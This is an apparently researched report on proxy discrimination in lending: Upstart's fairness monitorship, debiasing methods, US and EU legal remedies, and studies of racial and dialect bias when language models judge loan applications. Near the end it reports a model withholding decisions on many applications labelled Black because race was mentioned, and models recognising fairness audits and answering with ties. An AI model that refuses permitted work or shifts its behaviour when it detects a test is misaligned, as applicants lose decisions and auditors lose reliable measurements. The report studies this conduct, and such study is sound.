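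Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, because it cancels out variation that affects both models. Relman Colfax mainly argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter. The firm noted that Upstart was already willing to use a model whose performance could vary by more than the difference in dispute.

The uncertainty interval is an awkward measure of what matters, though, because it depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax calculated that the interval would shrink to about 5 points with 15 test samples, although it thought that was probably too narrow. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would barely have passed. With still more samples it might have failed, even though it would have been no less accurate and no more costly to investors.

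A more direct measure is how much accuracy a lender is willing to lose in other situations. Relman Colfax gave the example of a lender that keeps using a model until its accuracy falls by more than 5%. Such a lender can hardly reject a fairer model for a smaller drop. Upstart appears to have been stricter, since it typically considered a one-point improvement enough to justify the cost of updating its model. By that standard, a loss of 4.8 points was substantial. The company also argued that accuracy mattered more to it than to a traditional bank because it depended on investors who were very sensitive to errors in predicted risk.

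The monitor's strongest argument was that a lender following Upstart's rule, which required an alternative to score as well as the baseline, would rarely if ever adopt one. Developers tune the baseline to score as well as possible on one measure, so an alternative designed partly to reduce disparity will usually score slightly worse on that measure. Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing", but acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

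Nobody had to decide whether to use Model 2, because Upstart had replaced the baseline before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor never checked whether Model 2 would be less accurate for some groups, although its own conditions required this. It recommended that Upstart apply the method to future models. The disagreement over accuracy was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

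Upstart did adopt most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own search method, adversarial debiasing, which the company describes in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. In the usual version of this technique, a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's score, and training minimises

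prediction error − k × (the second model's error in guessing the group)

A larger k puts more weight on making the groups hard to tell apart. Upstart planned to use its version mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs, and to rely on more traditional searches between 0.80 and 0.90. In a joint statement published by Upstart (2024), its head of government affairs said the company's measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's, a claim the monitor did not verify.

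### How other lenders search

Upstart's refusal to accept a measured loss of accuracy was not unusual. Several people interviewed by Black and colleagues described lenders that would accept no loss at all. One said modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Others pointed out that the same lenders let a model's accuracy fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A few lenders, however, trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

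Most interviewees said their institutions mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. Other inputs can then serve the same function as the one removed, as the email provider did for the phone. Several interviewees said the method no longer worked for complex models.

Lenders' internal rules have made it harder to search well. Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models, to avoid any suggestion of using those traits. Some also hide disparity test results from them. One engineer described modellers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the hidden demographic data.

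Government examiners can also search for less discriminatory models. In January 2025, the CFPB described examinations of credit card lenders whose models contributed to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used open-source debiasing software to build alternatives, keeping each lender's type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared able to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

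This is useful evidence that the Upstart result was not a fluke, because the examiners worked with several models in a different market. But the CFPB named no lenders and published no figures, so outsiders cannot check what it meant by "comparable". The CFPB told the lenders to search for alternatives and to record how each one affected accuracy and why they chose the model they did. The lenders had begun this work when the report appeared.

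The same report shows how unwanted inputs can stay in a model when nobody searches for an alternative. Some car lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much. They also had no clear business justification for the inputs they had identified as the best predictors of protected traits.

### Who should have to search

In a traditional disparate impact case, the plaintiff must produce the less discriminatory alternative, but usually has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black and co-authors, argues that lenders should make a reasonable effort to search for alternatives themselves, because multiplicity means that an equally accurate model with less disparity exists in nearly every case. A lender can hardly call a disparity necessary if a modest search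 would have found such a model.

"Nearly every case" is stronger than the experiments support. Retraining produced no reliable gain on the German credit data, and the gains elsewhere were often small or came with reduced utility. But the argument for giving lenders the duty to search doesn't depend on an alternative always existing. It rests on lenders being able to search at the lowest cost, and before they use the model to refuse anyone credit.

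Whether it is fair to blame a lender for a disparity also depends on what it could have known at the time. Suppose two models look identical during development and the lender picks one at random. A year later, the applicants' records show that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the lender's choice by the data it had when it chose, but acknowledge that the later data may be a better guide to which model it should use from now on.

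How much accuracy a lender must give up remains an open question. In a summary of *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun say the search depends on whether an alternative must match the baseline's accuracy or may fall somewhat short. Better search methods can't settle that question, which divided Upstart and its monitor.

### Repairing alternative data instead of dropping it

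Searches that remove inputs can throw away useful information along with the proxy. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) proposes a way to keep inputs such as education and postcode. The lender trains a model that includes race as an input, then scores every applicant as if they were white. This method is a variant of Pope and Sydnor's correction, which gives every applicant the average value of the protected trait.

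Lam first sorts the inputs by how they relate to creditworthiness, and excludes those that merely correlate with race, such as hair length or musical taste. A postcode may reflect local job prospects as well as race, so it can stay if enough white borrowers live there for the model to separate the two. A historically Black college may fail this test because few or no white borrowers attended it. The lender would then have to remove or replace the input value for that college.

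Lam tested the method on a public survey of US mortgage borrowers, predicting who would fall at least 60 days behind. One model used all 1,012 inputs and race. A second left out race and the 89 inputs most correlated with being Black. A third used everything in training but scored everyone as white. Over 30 runs, dropping the inputs noticeably reduced accuracy, and the third model recovered most of the loss.

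The experiment used survey answers and loan details as stand-ins for alternative data and included no phone records or browsing histories. Its results cover only accuracy, so they don't show that the method would approve more Black applicants or reduce disparities.

Scoring everyone as white can make a disparity worse. In Gillis's college example, where both groups default at 10%, a lender that scored everyone as part of the majority would predict an average default rate of 10% for the majority and 12.5% for the minority. The gap would be 2.5 points, compared with 2 points for a model that ignored group membership.

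Lam acknowledges that Regulation B may not permit the method, since it bars lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction. Sharma's method adjusts the inputs that reveal a protected trait and keeps the trait itself out of the credit model, though a flexible model may undo the adjustment. No one has published a test of either method on a lender's live applications, so it is unclear whether repaired alternative data would widen access to credit in practice.

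## Which legal remedies changed lenders' models

Finding and repairing proxies costs a lender money and often makes its model less accurate, so many lenders will do it only if the law gives them a reason. A law can ban an input, require a link between an input and repayment, punish a lender for its model's effects or for the lender's own motives, or specify how the lender tests the model. Researchers have rarely measured whether any of these kinds of law changed a model. The best study of enforcement concerns mortgage lawsuits and does not cover alternative data.

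### Banning an input

The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, tells the lenders it covers to judge borrowers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It bars them from using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, or data from social networks, such as who an applicant's online friends are.

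Phone types and email providers don't appear in the directive. A lender could argue that an expensive phone is evidence of income, and a regulator could reply that a phone is not a financial circumstance. The directive may not apply to the German furniture shop, because it exempts some interest-free invoices that customers must pay within 14 days. By early December 2026 the ban was about two weeks old, too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

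Limits on what lending apps may read have existed for longer. In September 2022, the Reserve Bank of India told lenders that their apps must not access borrowers' files, media, contact lists or call logs. Apps may use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, to sign up a customer and check their identity. In May 2023, Google banned personal-loan apps on its Play store from reading contacts and photos, and it later extended the ban to the list of other apps on the phone. Kenya's 2022 rules for digital lenders are narrower, because they stop lenders from using a borrower's contacts to send messages about an unpaid debt but don't restrict credit scoring.

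These rules responded mainly to invasions of privacy and to debt collectors who shamed borrowers in front of friends and family, but they also cut off some of the most predictive alternative data. In the study of Indian loans from 2016 to 2018, call logs raised the AUC from 60.4% to 66%. A lender that obeys the central bank loses that gain, along with any proxy effects from the call logs. Some reliable borrowers with no other record may have lost access to credit.

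An app store can enforce a ban on reading contacts fairly easily, because an app has to ask the phone's operating system for permission. But the store can't monitor what the lender does next. No published study appears to compare Indian or Kenyan lenders' models before and after the rules, so it is unclear whether disparities fell or other inputs reproduced them.

A ban can also come after the lender has dropped the input. In its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General, the student lender Earnest agreed never to use school rank or a college's Cohort Default Rate in any model. Earnest had removed the default rate from its refinancing model in 2017, eight years earlier, so for that model the ban only prevents Earnest from using it again. The settlement does not ban degree type, which Earnest's models also used, or other facts about a college, such as its graduates' average income.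 It does bar Earnest from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts.

### Demanding a link to creditworthiness

Regulators could instead require lenders to show that each input is related to repaying a loan. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, collected statements from US agencies, a bank lobby group and a law firm, and found that all wanted some "nexus" between the data and creditworthiness but disagreed about what kind.

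| Who asked for it | Kind of nexus | Concern it seems to express |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Concrete | Simplicity |
| A Federal Reserve official | Obvious | Intuition |
| The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision | Sufficient | Disparate impact |
| Bank Policy Institute | Close | Disparate impact |
| A Federal Trade Commission official | Logical | Judging people by their group |
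| Goodwin Procter, a law firm | Significant | Consistency |

The adjectives matter because American courts tend to treat different wording as a different test. Courts have also struggled with the word "nexus". In a 2012 case about an injured oil worker, Justice Scalia called "substantial nexus" "an indeterminate phrase that lacks all pedigree".

Kesari and Verstraete argue that these tests fail because they merge separate questions about intuition, fairness, causation and accuracy. The answers can diverge, as they do for medical debt. Someone who can't pay a hospital bill may well struggle to repay a car loan, so the link is intuitive and arguably predictive, and a nexus test would have allowed lenders to use medical debt. The CFPB still banned it from credit decisions in January 2025, mainly because it thought people should not lose credit for falling ill. A federal court struck down the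 ban that July, before it took effect.

A lender that has to give a plausible explanation for each input can also usually find one afterwards. If a model found that people who drink coffee at breakfast repay more often, somebody would soon suggest that they are more alert and remember their bills.

Customers can also game the data that a model uses. Kesari and Verstraete give the example of an insurer that offers a discount for walking 10,000 steps a day. Walking more probably makes a customer healthier, but a customer can get the discount without walking by strapping the tracker to a dog. Credit files have similar weaknesses. Length of credit history would pass almost any nexus test, yet parents can lengthen a child's history by adding the child to their own card. Companies also sell "credit builder" cards that involve no lending. Customers deposit their own money and pay bills from it,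 and the company reports the activity to the credit scorers.

Kesari and Verstraete therefore want regulators to test what inputs do in practice. Lenders would check repeatedly whether each input still predicts repayment and how easily borrowers can game it. They would also disclose more data, as US mortgage lenders already do. If gaming proved rare, or did not leave borrowers with debts they couldn't repay, regulators could worry about it less. Kesari and Verstraete would also accept inputs whose link to repayment makes sense only after the fact, partly because borrowers find it harder to game a link they would never guess.

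That last advantage may disappear when lenders disclose their rules. In the Kenyan experiment, revealing the rule raised the standard model's error by 23%, and US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. A test for gaming also can't replace a test for proxies. Few people can change their first language to get a loan, so first language would do very well on a test for gaming, but it is a standard example of a proxy for national origin.

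None of the nexus tests that Kesari and Verstraete collected was a binding rule. They may still influence which inputs lenders try, since reviewers at US lenders commonly ask whether an input has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. No one has measured how many inputs this screening has kept out of models, or whether those inputs were the harmful ones.

### From effects to intent

Liability for disparate impact, by contrast, depends on the result and leaves the choice of inputs to the lender. Federal credit rules had recognised it since 1977. The CFPB removed it in a rule published on 22 April 2026, with an effective date of 21 July, according to Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026).

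Under the rule's new official commentary, a lender still breaks the law if it uses neutral-looking criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and it "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. For example, a lender that used postcodes to avoid Black borrowers would be liable.

The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does cover it, relying heavily on a phrase that forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. That phrase describes a consequence, whatever the motive. The credit statute has no similar phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the protected traits. The CFPB also argues that the old rule rested entirely on legislative history,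 mainly a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

The agency also had policy reasons. It feared that lenders were considering race to prevent disparities, a practice it thinks may be unconstitutional, and were avoiding new methods whose effects on protected groups were uncertain. It added that liability for effects could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit.

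The proposal attracted about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some of the objections are strong:

- The section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans has no language about consequences either, and the Supreme Court still read it as covering disparate impact. The CFPB replies that nearby provisions of that Act pointed to effects and that the credit statute has none like them.
- The credit statute tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that Congress may have meant different degrees of intent.
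- A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that the statute covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so. The CFPB replies that none of them analysed the text closely.
- Intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replies that this is a consequence of what Congress wrote.

The legal question is closer than either side suggests. The nearest comparison is the home-loan section, where the Supreme Court read similar words to allow liability for effects. But the Court gave little explanation, so a court could accept the CFPB's distinction. The answer to the last objection is the least satisfying to anyone worried about machine learning, because it defends the CFPB's reading of the statute but leaves the practical problem unsolved.

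### What intent means when nobody chose the proxy

In the old-phone example, training gives weight to a pure proxy that nobody chose. Under the effects test, a lender that refused old-phone users would probably lose the case regardless of its intent, because refusing people with an overdraft flag instead produces a smaller disparity and a lower default rate. Under the new commentary, the outcome depends on what the lender knew and wanted.

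| What the lender did | Liability for effects | Liability under the new commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Used phone age in order to refuse group B | Likely | Likely |
| Trained on phone age and never tested it | Likely | Unlikely |
| Learned from a test that the phone was a proxy and kept it anyway | Likely | Uncertain |

The lender in the last row knows the phone's effect, but it could say that it kept the phone to reduce defaults and tolerated the harm to group B. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a 1979 constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans. It held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

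The CFPB's own reasoning could help plaintiffs, however. In explaining the punitive-damages clause, the agency suggests that intentional conduct comes in degrees, such as "purposeful" and "knowing", and says that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". If a court applied that reading to proxies, a lender that knowingly kept a close proxy could be liable. The CFPB was discussing damages, though, and did not apply the idea to credit models.

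Before the rule, lawyers usually treated reliance on a close proxy as disparate treatment, even if the lender meant well. The new commentary seems narrower, since it requires an intention to help or harm people because of a protected trait. Courts will have to decide whether the older understanding still applies. This will be especially difficult when the proxy is a combination of 25 weak facts, because nobody selected the combination and no single fact contributes much.

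Lenders now take a risk when they test for proxies, because testing creates evidence of what they knew. Without it, they could plausibly plead ignorance. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined to add this to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

The word "advantaging" may also discourage lenders from repairing their models. Upstart adjusted graduates' incomes for schools where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group. An opponent could call that a neutral-looking criterion designed to help people because of their race. It is unclear whether the argument would succeed, but a cautious lender might drop the adjustment to avoid the legal risk.

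Plaintiffs can still use statistics in court. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that a disparity alone can't prove intentional discrimination, but the agency left the question to judges. A plaintiff could therefore combine a large disparity with other evidence, such as internal messages or a test result that the lender ignored.

### The challenges in court

Opponents have filed two lawsuits to overturn the rule. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, together with the companies BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS carries out statistical analyses for clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The companies' stake is partly commercial, because lenders may buy less testing if they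 no longer fear liability for effects. Public Citizen, whose lawyers are working on the case, reports that Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, also represents the plaintiffs.

According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, contradicted the statute, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also argue that the acting director's appointment makes the rule invalid. A court could accept the procedural arguments without deciding whether the statute covers disparate impact, and the CFPB might then try to issue the rule again.

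The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer reports that they also object to the rule's limits on special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders had offered loans to groups with poor access to credit. Those limits remove a remedy that does not require repairing a model.

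### Who still enforces liability for effects

Like the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. It did so in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Mortgage lenders still face possible claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. That doesn't help applicants for unsecured personal loans or credit cards, where lenders have more reason to use phone and browsing data.

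States have kept more of the disparate-impact doctrine than the federal government has. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil-rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey went further by adopting its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders into race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The outcome will affect how far a state can make up for weaker federal protection.

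The Earnest settlement shows which state claims are likely to last. Massachusetts alleged that using the college default rate broke its consumer-protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. One reason it gave was that using the rate violated the federal credit statute, an argument the CFPB's rule weakens for future cases. The state also alleged that discriminating against applicants by race was itself unfair, and that failing to test models for disparities was an unfair practice, and neither of these claims depends on the CFPB's agreement.

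A bank that lends nationwide may therefore keep its existing tests. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that the rule would probably change little about how banks organise fair-lending compliance, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. A small online lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to keep its tests. It is too early for data on either kind of lender.

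### What lawsuits did to mortgage decisions

There is better evidence that enforcement can change lending decisions. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, assembled US fair-lending legal actions from 1991 to 2023 and matched them to mortgage applications. It compared lenders that had settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers with local competitors that had not been sued, before and after the settlements.

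This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a sued bank's denial rate for Black applicants falls from 33% to 28%, while its competitors' rate falls from 30% to 29%. The method attributes 1 point of the sued bank's 5-point fall to changes in the local market, since its competitors' rate also fell by 1 point, and the other 4 points to the lawsuit.

The actual results were close to this. Before the lawsuits, the sued banks' denial rate for Black applicants was 3 percentage points higher than their competitors'. Afterwards, they reduced that rate by nearly 4 points, about a third of the original gap between their denial rates for Black and white applicants. The change lasted at least four years. These banks also made loans to a larger share of Black applicants, and Maury and colleagues report circumstantial evidence that the extra borrowers were creditworthy.

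Lawsuits seem to have influenced other lenders too. In cities where a lender faced enforcement, lenders that had not been sued reduced their denial rate for Black applicants by 1 percentage point. If they were reacting to the lawsuit, comparing the sued lenders with them understates the lawsuit's total effect.

The lawsuits may not have caused all of the improvement, because plaintiffs don't choose banks at random. They may sue when a bank's denial rate is unusually high, and an unusually high rate often falls by itself. The change persisted and other lenders responded, which makes this less likely to explain the whole effect but doesn't rule it out. Scrutiny in general may also explain part of the improvement. Maury and colleagues cite research by An and co-authors, who found that lending to minority borrowers rose after bank supervisors issued enforcement orders, most of which had little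 to do with fair lending.

Removing enforcement may have the opposite effect. Maury and colleagues also describe a study by Ballew and Pears, which found that federal fair-lending actions fell by 99% after the change of administration in 2017. The study found that banks then charged Black and Hispanic borrowers higher interest rates relative to other borrowers, and that the increase was especially large at banks that had faced enforcement before.

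None of this research concerns alternative data, and the lawsuits often challenged practices other than scoring models. Many complaints alleged that banks gave loan officers too much freedom to override scores or adjust prices. Others alleged that banks avoided Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. A bank can respond by limiting its officers' discretion or opening a branch, without retraining a model. The study also does not show what would happen if plaintiffs had to prove intent, because the lawsuits it covers took place while federal rules still recognised disparate impact.

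### Duties to test, record and report

Some remedies leave the model's inputs and results open and regulate the lender's procedures. Earnest's settlement is the most detailed example among the cases described here. The company promised to:

- appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, with a chairperson responsible for fair-lending testing;
- let any employee report concerns about bias to that team without reprisal;
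- test its underwriting models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of models that records the algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results for each one;
- store each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price, along with the repayment record of anyone who took a loan.

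These duties address specific failures the state alleged, such as the lack of disparate-impact testing. The inventory would have helped the investigators, who had to reconstruct which inputs the company had used and when. An outside expert could use the stored records to repeat most of the tests described earlier, but would have to estimate applicants' race, which the settlement's list doesn't include.

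The settlement does not specify how large a disparity is too large. It also does not explicitly require Earnest to search for a less discriminatory alternative, although the company must modify its models where necessary to comply with the law. Under the settlement, changes in regulatory guidance may also call for a new test, so the CFPB's 2026 rule, which relaxed the federal standard, could be a reason for Earnest to test again.

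Earnest has to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the state within about 11 months, then send annual reports for three more years. It doesn't have to publish these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing has changed any weights in a model. No public evidence shows that approval rates for Black or Hispanic applicants have risen as a result.

Regulators can also offer protection in exchange for information. In a no-action letter, an agency tells a company that it does not currently plan to take enforcement action over a particular practice. The CFPB issued its first to Upstart in September 2017, covering the company's model's compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Upstart agreed to share lending data and compare its model with a traditional one, and that comparison produced the approval figures the CFPB published in 2019. The CFPB issued a second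 letter in November 2020, intended to last three years.

The no-action letter lasted about 18 months. Upstart wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the CFPB wanted time to review them. Rather than wait, Upstart asked the CFPB to end the letter, which it did in June 2022. A no-action letter is better suited to a product that changes little than to a machine-learning model, which a lender may want to update more often than a regulator can examine it.

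The letter does not seem to have changed how Upstart used schools. Upstart already had the letter when it was grouping schools by average test scores, and it announced a different approach only after the Student Borrower Protection Center submitted test applications and senators asked questions. Regular reports to a regulator had not led to that change. A lender also gains little from such a letter now, because federal agencies no longer bring the disparate-impact claims it protects against.

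The EU's AI Act would impose procedural duties on every lender that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, even if no one has complained. It classifies these systems as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, they may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which could spare European auditors some of the guesswork that American ones face.

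Like Earnest's settlement, the Act sets no maximum disparity, so its effect will depend largely on technical standards and on how closely national authorities check the paperwork. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European applicant who suspects a proxy has to rely mainly on equality, consumer-credit and data-protection law. The Finnish man who was refused credit in 2015 used equality law, and the tribunal issued its order almost three years after the refusal.

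## Unwanted proxies found in language models and reward models

A credit model gives weight to whatever predicted repayment among past borrowers. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of varied text, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. Although it isn't fitted to repayment records, it can still read a loan application and recommend a decision. Lenders don't normally let an unmodified chatbot decide on loans, but researchers have asked chatbots to make these decisions to see which facts about an applicant change the answer.

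### Mortgage decisions by language models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining a Black or white race label with one of three credit scores and leaving everything else unchanged. In April 2024, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10%. As with the invented borrower who applied to Upstart from different schools, any average difference between the Black and white versions must come from the label.

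They then replaced the label with weaker signals, and finally restored it and told the model to be unbiased.

| What differed between applications | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated as Black, not white | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Typically Black name, not a typically white one | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City with the state's highest share of Black residents, not the lowest | No clear change | +0.06 points |
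| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No clear change | +0.14 points |

The label lowered approvals as much as a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score would have. Its effect was larger for weaker applicants, reaching 13.3 points at a credit score of 654. But the label is a direct input, like sex in the Finnish lender's score. Only the names and cities test for proxies, and their effects were much smaller.

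All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for applicants labelled Black. The models' approval decisions varied more. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all applications labelled white but only 74% of those labelled Black, apparently because the mention of race triggered objections. A lender using it would have left many Black applicants without a decision.

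Unlike a language model, a credit scorecard can't follow an instruction to be fair. The one-line instruction worked, but the wording mattered. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial gaps in open models from mid-2024 and warn that such instructions may hide a bias without removing it.

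In conference slides with the same title as the earlier paper, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) asked whether the race label could have helped a lender. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans with known outcomes. When they withheld race, the model recommended rates 0.06 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and down payments, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disclosed race, the gap was 0.43 points. Withholding race removed most of the gap, perhaps because the form contained few other facts from which the model could infer it.

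The slides also report that Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, which is weak evidence that the label had no commercial value. The estimate is consistent with a delinquency rate for Black borrowers anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than for similar white borrowers.

### What newer models do with names

Two studies from 2026 used names to signal race and found no clear gap in loan decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. It approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one. This result would be very unlikely if Gemma 3 had the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found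 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference. The lending tests used only 12 basic credit files, and the test that ranked loan applicants was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. Neither study stated applicants' race outright, so neither shows how newer models respond to an explicit race label, which mattered most in 2024.

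In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for hiring bias using pairs of CVs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The researchers suspect that the adjustments developers made after initial training caused the reversal. A proxy in a credit model usually favours whichever group repaid more often in the data, but a language model's developers can reverse a bias without any new evidence about the people being assessed.

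Language models can also recognise a fairness test, which a credit formula can't. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups. The models always declared a tie, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave the same responses when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference, but such a test can't reveal one either. The researchers therefore also used applications of varying quality, which the models identified as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

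A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still hold information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference between Black-name and white-name applications in Gemma's internal calculations. When they multiplied that difference by up to 40 and added it to the calculations for 32 approved applications with white names, nearly all of the approvals became refusals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing the name alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment shows that Gemma holds information about race that could influence a decision, but not that the information normally does. Similarly, Gillis's finding that ordinary mortgage data could predict age doesn't show that information about age normally influences lending decisions.

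*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a plainer proxy, the sender's name on a bank deposit. It tested seven models on reading bank statements as a mortgage officer's assistant would. The researchers, some of whom work for the mortgage technology company Tidalwave, added deposits that showed only the sender's name and asked which "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names. They flagged names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script most often, at 92.4%. Writing the same names in Latin letters reduced this to 52.9%.

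This resembles a credit proxy more closely than the race label does. A mortgage officer may have good reason to ask where money came from, but the models used the language of a name in place of that fact. It is a poor substitute because millions of people with such names live and bank in the United States. It also tracks national origin, a protected trait. The benchmark did not measure whether these flags would lead to refusals, but an officer who relied on them could ask some applicants for far more paperwork than others.

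### Judging people by how they write

An applicant's dialect can reveal their background even if the application omits their name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. The researchers asked language models what the writer was like and compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

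Most of the models associated African American English with more negative traits than any survey of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans had recorded since the 1930s. The same models gave comparatively favourable descriptions when the prompt named the writer's race. In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. Larger models were no less prejudiced, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' open statements about race and their associations with the dialect.

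A lender that let a language model read applicants' own words could therefore bring race back into the decision. But this proxy probably has a different cause from one in a credit score. A credit score counts an old phone against applicants because people with old phones defaulted more often. A language model can learn a stereotype because many people wrote it down, which makes it useful for predicting text even if it is false. Repayment records would not correct the stereotype, because the model never trained on them.

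Later work has found the same prejudice in more models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models with adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" and "risky". They calculated

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English)

where the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the adjective, adjusted for the adjective's length. A positive q for "risky" means that the dialect makes the word more likely. All ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to worse adjectives. Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety, did better than American English when the model was assessing a tenant but worse when it was choosing a roommate. The Nigerian results are less certain, because a language model wrote those sentences, although native speakers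 checked them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when the models compared two tweets directly, as a recruiter might compare candidates. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, although naming race had produced kinder descriptions in Hofmann and colleagues' study. Neither of these later studies included the leading commercial models of 2026.

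The one study here that measured financial decisions rather than adjectives found much smaller effects. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite real complaints to the CFPB, each in 36 styles suggesting different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. Styles suggesting older, more educated or wealthier customers did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The study did not test African American English.

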